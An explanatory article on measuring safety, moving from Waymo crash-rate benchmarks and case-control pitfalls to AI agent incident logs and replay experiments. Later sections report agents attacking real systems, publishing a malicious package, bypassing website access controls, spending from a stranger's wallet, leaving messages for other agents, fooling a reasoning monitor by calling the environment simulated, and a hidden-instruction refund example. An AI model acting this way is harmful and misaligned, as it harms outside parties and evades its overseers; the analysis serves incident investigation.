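By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the cars' crashes per million miles on its data page with an estimate for people driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
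| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 182. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It doesn't analyse deaths separately because it considers the mileage still too low to give a statistically significant result.

Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the human crash rate. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does three quarters of its driving downtown, people driving the same mix of streets would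 have a rate of 5. A robotaxi rate of 3 would be slightly higher than the citywide human rate but 40% lower than the human rate on the same mix of streets.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles are in the human data, but when a Waymo car hits someone else's car, only one vehicle belongs to Waymo. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

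Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because its data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

### Crashes that nobody reported

Human drivers often don't report crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The correction comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. But the airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without this correction, so the correction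 can't account for most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the insurance institute, removed the automated-vehicle crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported and left the human figures unchanged. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%.

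Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Without the filter, Waymo's driverless cars would have had 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, and would have looked 83% more dangerous than people. Knowing the mileage therefore helps little unless the same definition of a crash applies to both groups.

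The filter relies on judgement, and the companies wrote the descriptions. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the federal reports mentioned police involvement. They found it mentioned for 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably overcounted Waymo crashes.

### Where the estimates disagree

Teoh and colleagues found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. (In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.) But on Waymo's data page, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two sources measure different outcomes over different years, but comparing their human injury rates shows another reason for the gap.

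| Injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | Los Angeles | Austin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's human benchmark | 1.95 | 2.49 | 3.25 | 6.71 |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 4.56 |
| Teoh and colleagues' human rate | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Waymo's cars, through June 2026 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Without the correction, the two human rates almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's human rate is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that the two rates reflect different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, and acknowledge that Waymo operated in only part of it. Waymo gives more weight to the denser streets where its cars mostly drive. That is probably the fairer comparison, but it relies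 on estimates of how far people drive in each small part of the city, and errors in those estimates would make the benchmark wrong.

Waymo's current injury rate is still below Teoh and colleagues' lower human rates, by 47% in San Francisco, 50% in Los Angeles, 58% in Phoenix and 63% in Austin. These figures probably understate the difference, because Waymo's count includes injuries that were never reported to the police. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, but the 82% figure depends on the benchmark.

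Independent researchers have also raised the issue of empty cars. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and about half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag point is persuasive because airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

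The benchmark average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think this is a reasonable baseline, but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober.

### A case-control study made entirely of crashes

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) uses a different method that doesn't require mileage. The full dataset has 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, and about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars in California. The matched analysis paired each of 548 California crashes of highly automated vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles that had the same location, road type, day of the week and time of day. Where a location had too few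 human-driven crashes, the analysis used crashes from similar places within five miles.

| Circumstance of the crash | Odds ratio, automated against human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret these as differences in risk. They suggest, for example, that shadows and changing light at dawn and dusk may interfere with an automated car's sensors.

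In this study, however, the "cases" are crashes of automated cars and the "controls" are crashes of human-driven cars. No record describes a car that made the same turn at the same hour without hitting anything. Abdel-Aty and Ding say they set out to explore how the crashes differ "rather than comparing accidents and non-accidents". In their supplement, they call a direct comparison "still not viable" because people drive so much more than automated cars do. The odds ratios can therefore show whether dusk is more common among automated cars' crashes than among human drivers' crashes, but not whether automated cars are more likely than people to crash at dusk.

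Waymo's data page gives the number of rear-end crashes that caused injuries, along with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Rear-end | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 88 | 94 |
| Human benchmark | 169 | 854 |

Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end collisions per mile than human drivers, and 89% fewer other injury crashes. An analyst who had only the crash counts would calculate an odds ratio of (88/94) / (169/854), or about 4.7, and might wrongly conclude that the cars were especially prone to rear-end collisions. The ratio is high because the reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions than for other injury crashes. Similarly, an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk could mean that automated cars are safer than people at those hours, but by a smaller margin than at other times.

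The result could also arise because automated cars and people drive at different times. If automated cars did 20% of their driving at dawn or dusk and people did 5%, the odds ratio would be 4.75 even if the light had no effect on anyone's risk. Matching the crashes by time of day should reduce this problem, but an automated car's crash at 6 p.m. and the human crashes matched to it will usually have happened in the same light, so the estimate depends on the few sets in which the light differed. It might differ because the crashes happened in different seasons or because a company and a police officer described the same dusk differently.

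There are other reasons to give the dawn and dusk figure little weight. According to the supplement, 2.6% of the 548 automated crashes (about 14) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human ones. The odds ratio before matching was therefore about 0.5, the opposite direction from the matched result. Matching can legitimately reverse a result, as it would in the earlier example of monitored deployments, but a tenfold change based on about 14 crashes calls for caution. The model also adjusts for the type of collision and the severity of the injuries, which partly result from how the crash happened. The turning result is based on more crashes (about 59), but before matching there was almost no difference between automated crashes (10.8%) and human ones (10.5%).

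### What later crash data add

Jang also compares only crashes, but presents the results as a difference in the mix of crash types and warns that they don't show how often the cars crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share). Jang explains that this finding and the turning result, which seem to conflict, aren't directly comparable, partly because the later study covers only driverless operation and separates turns across traffic from other turns.

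Comparing crashes per mile gives a clearer answer, at least for Waymo. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404 for the same mileage. That 96% reduction makes it unlikely that turning is a general weakness of Waymo's current cars, though Abdel-Aty and Ding studied earlier vehicles from several companies.

Jang also gets some information about risk from crashes alone. In a rear-end collision, the driver in front is often just unlucky, so the number of times a group of cars gets hit roughly indicates how much the group drives. Researchers can then compare that number with how often the group hits other cars. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one striking car for every eight struck.

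If driverless cars caused other drivers to hit them by braking abruptly, the method would exaggerate their safety. There is no sign of this in Teoh and colleagues' figures, which use actual miles. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. Those figures are based on 2 striking and 13 struck Waymo cars, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to Jang's.

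### Three cars in a construction closure

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem returned despite Waymo's corrective steps. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It also stopped freeway rides outside California. It had been offering them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

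The suspension doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, while the closure incidents were near misses on a freeway. A car could have an excellent crash record on city streets and still handle freeway roadworks badly.

Three entries can't show whether the fault was rare or routine without a count of how often Waymo's cars came to an active freeway closure and stayed out. Entering three times in 3,000 approaches would be a failure rate of 0.1%, while entering three times in 30 would be 10%. Miles would be a poor denominator here because most freeway miles contain no closure.

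A reviewer could begin with other Waymo cars that reached the Burlingame closure during the same hours. If 200 arrived and 197 stayed out, the reviewer could compare the two groups for traffic, lighting, cone positions and whether the car's map already included the closure. If only three arrived and all three went in, the cars fail routinely at that kind of closure, even if such closures are rare. The cars presumably ran much the same software, so the three entries may be the same failure happening three times, and the reviewer would also need records of cars approaching many other closures.

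To find those approaches, Waymo would have to search all its freeway logs by the same rule, including trips that nobody complained about. It could then compare how often its cars entered closures, per approach, before and after the changes it made in May, though a short run of successes wouldn't be enough to show whether the changes worked. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo would need to know what share of people enter the same closures, which roadside cameras might show.

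The department didn't need any of this information before acting. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes its finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", and a car driving among road workers can justify a suspension even if it rarely happens. But the failure rate matters for deciding what to fix. If the cars fail only at one unusual layout, Waymo may need only a narrow correction, while failures at many kinds of closure would suggest a broader problem with how the cars recognise closures.

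### Which practice makes the cars safer?

The comparison with human drivers measures the effect of Waymo's whole service, which includes the sensors, software, maps, remote staff, testing before each release and choice of where to operate. Even if the 82% reduction is exactly right, it doesn't show how much each of these contributes or whether another company would benefit from copying one of them.

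Injury crashes involving no other vehicle were among those that fell most, with 2 for Waymo's cars against 72 for the human benchmark. Waymo's cars also ran into other cars far less often. Together, these drops suggest that much of the benefit comes from how the cars themselves drive. This fits Waymo's explanation that its cars are designed not to speed and can't be drunk or distracted, but the figures don't separate those advantages from others, such as better sensors.

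The age of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of the difference in injury claims between them and human-driven vehicles. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and new cars have safety features that older ones lack. But Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven ones.

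Early figures from San Francisco suggest that removing the driver doesn't by itself reduce crashes. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's had significantly more. Both companies operated in the same city, so something else about their cars or operations probably mattered. But they differed in many ways, and comparing two companies can't show which difference was responsible. The data were also limited, covering only about a million miles for Waymo and about three quarters of a million for Cruise.

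Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software can handle situations in which people died. But human drivers had crashed in every simulated situation, so the software could only match them or do better. To find out whether it causes crashes that people avoid, researchers would also have to simulate ordinary trips that ended safely. The test also covers the software as a whole, so it can't identify which part helped.

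There is even less evidence about oversight practices. Waymo's cars can ask a person at a remote centre for information in unusual situations, and Waymo credits this with helping it expand safely. An outside audit found that the programme follows industry best practices, but that doesn't show how many crashes it prevents. A reviewer would need to compare similar situations with and without remote help. The cars presumably ask for help in harder situations, so comparing all situations could make the help look dangerous.

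Waymo tests each new release against a set of acceptance criteria, but its public crash analysis combines all releases because, it says, splitting up the miles would make the results less precise. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need roughly 530 million miles on each of two releases for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in their crash rates. That is almost twice the distance its cars had driven in total by June 2026. Detecting a halving of the rate would take about 75 million miles on each.

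Waymo could randomly assign a new safeguard to part of its fleet, so that the cars with and without it drove in similar conditions. Injuries are so rare that Waymo could detect only a very large effect on them. It could instead measure a more common outcome, such as near-crashes, but these tend to understate how much a factor affects crashes.

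## Logs of AI agent runs with and without incidents

A fleet's mileage shows how often its cars crash, but not how the trips that ended in a crash differed from the others. Such differences can be easier to study in AI agents, because the software that operates an agent usually saves a transcript of every run. The transcript contains the instructions, the agent's commands, their results and often the model's written reasoning. Uneventful runs leave the same kind of record as harmful ones, and the software makes it before anyone knows how the run will end.

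A reviewer with a full set of transcripts can use the nested design described earlier, comparing each harmful run with a few randomly chosen runs that had reached the same point without doing harm. But the reviewer still has to find the harmful runs, and transcripts can't show the effect of a safeguard if all of the runs had it or none did.

### Ten runs out of 122

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. This led AISI to discover the attempt to pressure an open-source maintainer, mentioned earlier as a near miss. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with one already in use. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total.

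The alert led staff to a single run. They stopped the whole evaluation within an hour, then went through all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. They found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten runs, starting on 25 July. If AISI had relied on the alert alone, it would have counted the other 121 runs as uneventful and been wrong about nine of them.

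The cases here are runs with unsanctioned actions, because AISI has found no real-world harm from them. AISI counted 19 such actions in ten runs, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so runs are a better unit to count than actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs.

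| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

### Was it the model?

The other six models together had one such run in 79, or 1.3%. The odds ratio for Mythos 5 is (9/34) / (1/78), or about 21. The risk ratio is lower, at 16.5, because the outcome was common in Mythos 5's runs. If the choice of model made no difference and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would have at least nine of the ten such runs about one time in 3,000.

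The size of the difference is much less certain. Because there was only one case among the other models, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.5 to 170. The five models with no cases had only about nine runs each on average, and a model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. If five of the nine Mythos 5 runs with incidents had them only because of such messages, excluding those five would give an odds ratio of (4/34) / (1/78), or about 9, with an interval from about 1 to 85.

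A fair comparison also requires the models to have had similar tasks. AISI's incident report doesn't break down each model's runs by range or by prompt, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, so Mythos 5 would look worse than it is if it received the faulty prompt more often than the other models did.

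For the faulty prompt to explain the whole risk ratio of 16.5, it would have to be at least 16.5 times as common in Mythos 5's runs as in the others. Even if all 43 of Mythos 5's runs had it, no more than four of the other 79 could. AISI also reports that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. But with so few cases, the true risk ratio could be as low as about 2, and a smaller difference in how common the prompt was could explain that.

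The runs may also have differed in length. Willison's (2026) blog post describes a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the most serious run lasted more than 34 hours. AISI ended all the runs on 28 July, so an agent that had started that morning had little time to do anything wrong. If Mythos 5's runs were on average twice as long as the others, its risk per hour would be about 8 times as high, not 16.5. A nested comparison avoids this problem by comparing an agent that did something wrong in its twentieth hour only with agents that also reached their twentieth hour.

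Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than most of the other models, but the 122 runs can't show by how much. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran a more balanced test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using the same 100 simulated scenarios for eight models.

### Conditions that never changed

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both conditions may well have been necessary, but they were also present in the 112 runs without unsanctioned action, so they can't explain why it occurred in the other ten.

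All ten cases and all 112 comparison runs had internet access, so comparing them can't show whether access contributed to the incidents. The odds ratio from the two-by-two table is (10/0) / (112/0), which is undefined. Running the same evaluation another thousand times wouldn't help, because those runs would have internet access too. Similarly, if everyone in a town smoked, researchers could never discover that cigarettes cause lung cancer by comparing residents who had it with residents who didn't.

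| Condition | In AISI's 122 runs | Runs that would allow a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Always open | The same tasks with a restricted network |
| Developers' cyber filters | Always off | The same tasks with the filters on |
| Instruction not to deceive people or misuse internet access | Never given | The same tasks with the instruction |
| Monitoring built to stop a run in progress | Never present | The same tasks with such monitoring |
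| Faulty prompt | Present in some runs | AISI's existing runs |

Evaluators don't need the comparison to know that an agent with no internet connection can't contact a stranger online. It is harder to know whether partial measures would work, such as letting agents download tools but blocking them from posting anything, or adding one sentence about staying in scope. AISI hadn't thought such an instruction necessary for models with alignment training, and its 122 runs can't show how many of the ten cases it would have prevented.

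Runs from other evaluations would add some variation, but they could mislead. AISI says it restricts network access in all its other evaluations. If agents in those evaluations never attacked anyone, the reason might be the restrictions, or that the agents weren't asked to hack into anything. To separate the two explanations, a reviewer would need runs of hacking tasks on restricted networks, or of harmless tasks on open ones.

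AISI can, however, compare runs with and without the faulty prompt. Suppose 20 of Mythos 5's 43 runs had the prompt, including six of its nine cases. The odds ratio would be (6/3) / (14/20), or about 2.9, which would fit AISI's suspicion that impossible tasks encourage misbehaviour. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 13, so nine cases would be too few to establish even whether the prompt is associated with misbehaviour.

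AISI is now introducing tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. All three are sensible on general grounds. But if AISI introduces them everywhere at once, its future logs will have the same limitation in reverse, because every run will have all three.

### Searching for the missed cases

AISI could read every transcript from one evaluation. Anthropic's search started with far more, about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the search had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems.

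The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is investigating the incidents independently. The missed set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who chose comparison runs in July from everything outside the three known incidents could have included that run as an uneventful one.

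Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unnoticed ones. Anthropic could test the search by hiding realistic invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it catches.

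Reading a random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts could leave many incidents undetected. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 472,000 missed incidents. They would learn more by focusing on the kinds of run most likely to go wrong, such as long hacking tasks, and recording what share of each kind they read.

Anthropic's result does not rule out milder events, such as an agent probing an outside system and then leaving it alone. A reviewer would have to decide whether those events count as cases before selecting comparison runs, or some runs that contain them will be included among the uneventful ones.

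### Flags and false alarms

The 9.2 million transcripts were flagged at that stage only for signs of internet access, which plenty of harmless work involves, so they don't count as false alarms. The false alarms would be transcripts that Claude reported as possible break-ins and that people then cleared. Those would make good comparison cases for studying how a real attack differs from activity that merely resembles one.

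The same logs can be used to test monitors. Anthropic ran several on its incident transcripts. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied closely, while those in the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run ends, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

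A monitor that flagged every run would catch all three incidents, so catching them doesn't show that a monitor is usable. Anthropic would also have to run the monitor on transcripts in which nothing went wrong, to count its false alarms.

The reasoning monitor's failure also suggests a risk in using one AI model to label another's transcripts. If agents that do harm tend to write persuasive excuses, the labelling model will class some harmful runs as uneventful. It could also mislabel the factor being studied, such as whether a task looked realistic. A reviewer should judge this from what the agent saw, not from the agent's statement that the task was a simulation.

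### Drawing comparison runs

The apparent risk depends heavily on which runs are used for comparison. The right pool is much smaller than 481 million, because most of those runs gave the agent no opportunity to attack anything, and a single run can leave several transcripts if the agent hands part of its work to other agents.

| Pool | Transcripts | Known runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
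| Cyber evaluations in the first search | About 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Everything in the widest search | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The four incidents account for seven runs because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four runs of one evaluation. The first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second, though both cover the same models and almost the same incidents. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 is higher than either, but it uses a broader definition of a case and comes from a single evaluation. None of the three rates measures how often incidents occur in ordinary use.

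To study why agents with internet access attack real systems, a reviewer should draw runs from cyber evaluations in which the agent had that access, including the set that Anthropic missed at first. For each harmful run, the reviewer would choose the moment just before the agent committed to the attack and look for other runs that had lasted at least that long.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent reached the real internet at about its 30th action and had decided on its plan by about the 69th, but it didn't succeed until around the 1,400th. Nearly all of its hundreds of failed attempts to get past obstacles came after the decision, so someone who read the whole transcript might mistake them for a warning sign. The useful evidence is in the first 60 or so actions, and the reviewer should cut the comparison transcripts at the same point.

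A well-drawn sample can't make up for having so few cases. The four runs of Opus 4.7 are closer to one event than to four, since they shared a model, a task and a target. Even if they were separate incidents, a condition present in half of the comparison runs would appear in all four by chance one time in 16.

Milder events could supply more cases, and runs in which the agent stopped on its own could show what stops an attack. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a copy of the internet. It stopped when it later realised its mistake. Other agents may have realised that they were on the real internet before they affected anything. Comparing those runs with the incidents could show whether some kinds of evidence lead a model to the right conclusion sooner than others.

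### One partner's environments

One outside partner had built the environments where all four of Anthropic's incidents took place. In each one, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

All four incidents occurred in environments the partner built, but how strongly this implicates the partner depends on what share of Anthropic's other cyber evaluations it also built. Suppose its work was no worse than anyone else's. If it built 90% of the other evaluations, all four incidents would fall in its environments about two times in three. If it built 10%, that would happen once in 10,000 times.

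A reviewer would also want to know how the partner's environments made a difference. They might have left the internet open more often, or they might have made an attack more likely once it was open. Here is an invented set of 100,000 runs in which only the first explanation is true.

| | Runs | Internet open by mistake | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's environments | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
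| Other environments | 50,000 | 100 | 0 |

In the partner's environments, 1 in 500 runs with an open connection led to an incident. At that rate, we would expect only 0.2 incidents in the other environments, so the zero in the last row isn't evidence that their tasks were safer. The obvious fix would be better network checks. If the other environments had also left the connection open in 2,000 runs without an incident, the partner's prompts and tasks would be a more likely cause, although four incidents would still be too few to prove it.

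To find out which task features mattered, a reviewer could compare runs within the partner's own environments. Some runs with an accidental connection may have had prompts that stated the scope clearly, and the reviewer could check whether incidents were rarer in those runs. Comparing runs from one partner removes many other differences between builders, such as how hard they make their tasks.

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose in its incident, which shows that an agent can go after real people without a hidden configuration mistake. METR may be able to learn more, because Anthropic has agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well as the incident transcripts.

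### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI publishes reports on its agents' misbehaviour, each covering one case. It published the first six on 16 September 2026, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) in Fortune. In one case, an agent looking up public data got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed records. In another, an agent paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

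Forlini gives dates and descriptions of the 19 cases but not the number of runs OpenAI searched, so readers can't tell whether the cases came from a thousand runs or a hundred million. Without uneventful runs of the same tasks for comparison, they also can't tell what set the 19 apart. The cases can still show that a kind of behaviour is possible, and sometimes how it happened.

Most of the 19 cases took place in May or June, but that doesn't show that the problem has since faded. OpenAI didn't learn of three of the four newest cases, all from June, until August or September. If discovery often takes two or three months, many cases from the autumn would still have been unknown in mid-October.

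OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs, all at the same time. The first three changes should reduce the number of cases, while the wider monitoring should detect a larger share of them, so the published count could rise even if the actual number fell.

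A list of published cases is also weak evidence of which company's models are riskier. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from an organisation that evaluates models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, account for 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. The collection includes only incidents with enough public detail, so a company that describes its failures more fully will appear more often.

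OpenAI could answer more questions with its own logs than it does in its case reports. In the hospital-data case, the AI grader marked some of the agent's responses correct despite the unauthorised access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that graders that miss cheating reward it, so models cheat more in later training. OpenAI could test this by measuring how often the grader missed cheating in each training environment, and whether cheating then increased more in the environments where the grader missed it most often. It would have to compare environments or stages of training instead of single runs, because a reward in one run changes the model used in all later runs.

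Even two more numbers would make the hospital-data report more useful to readers outside the company: how many other runs came up against the website's access controls, and how many of those runs stopped there. If 999 out of 1,000 stopped, investigators should look for what was unusual about the one that didn't. If none stopped, the cause is probably something the runs had in common, and comparing them won't reveal it.

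## Replaying an incident with one thing changed

When every recorded run shares a condition, investigators can still learn what that condition does by running the system again without it. Because an AI agent is software, they can often restore its recorded state at a chosen moment, change one item and run it from there many times. Each rerun is called a replay.

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different endings. Investigators therefore compare rates:

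effect of the change = share of changed replays that end in harm − share of unchanged replays that end in harm

Suppose an agent does harm in 40 of 50 unchanged replays and in 10 of 50 replays with one added instruction. The instruction lowers the rate of harm by 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 76. Differences between companies, models or tasks, which could distort a comparison of logs, can't explain this result because both sets of replays share the same history and the investigators decide which ones get the instruction.

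*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that replays from a saved state identify the average difference between two choices. The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, even the random-number generators. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that restarting from a saved state with one change doesn't prove causation by itself. Investigators must also state how they assigned the change, how often they repeated the replay and what else might have differed.

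### Replays with nothing changed

An unchanged replay shows whether the recorded outcome was typical. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Recognising a real company therefore does not reliably stop this model, though the transcript alone could suggest that it does.

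Anthropic then edited the record to use a fictional company name, and the model never stopped. When Anthropic instead began the model's reasoning with a statement that the systems were real, the model always stopped. Inserting any text might affect the model's behavior, so the natural comparison for this second edit is a neutral insertion rather than the 5.5% figure. The model stopped 14% of the time with a neutral insertion, so the statement itself added 86 percentage points.

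*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses unchanged replays to find the step at which a run went wrong. The method resamples one step from the same model, lets the agent continue, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which resampling still makes a detectable difference.

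In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The decision is the step to blame. Rerunning the agent from the lookup sometimes prevents the refund, but only because the agent then has to decide again, and rerunning it from the confirmation never does.

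Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. In one of Shah's tests of such a failure, each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone prevents the failure 70% of the time, and redrawing both prevents it 91% of the time. Adding the two single effects would give 140%, because it counts twice the cases in which either redraw alone would prevent the failure. Shah averages each step's contribution over the cases in which the other step is and isn't redrawn. This should give 45.5% for each step, and the method estimated 44% and 45%. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples like this one, where the cause is known in advance.

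### Changing what the agent knows

Replays can show that an obvious remedy wouldn't have worked. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. Anthropic reran the model from the attack with different clues added to the record.

| Added to the record | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
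| A notice from the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

The model had already identified the company as real, but it had assumed that it was allowed to attack. Making real companies easier to recognise, as someone reading the transcript might have recommended, would therefore have done almost nothing.

An instruction's position can matter as much as its content. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope into the record of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Without the reminder, the model never stopped in the replays. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one more turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three more turns did.

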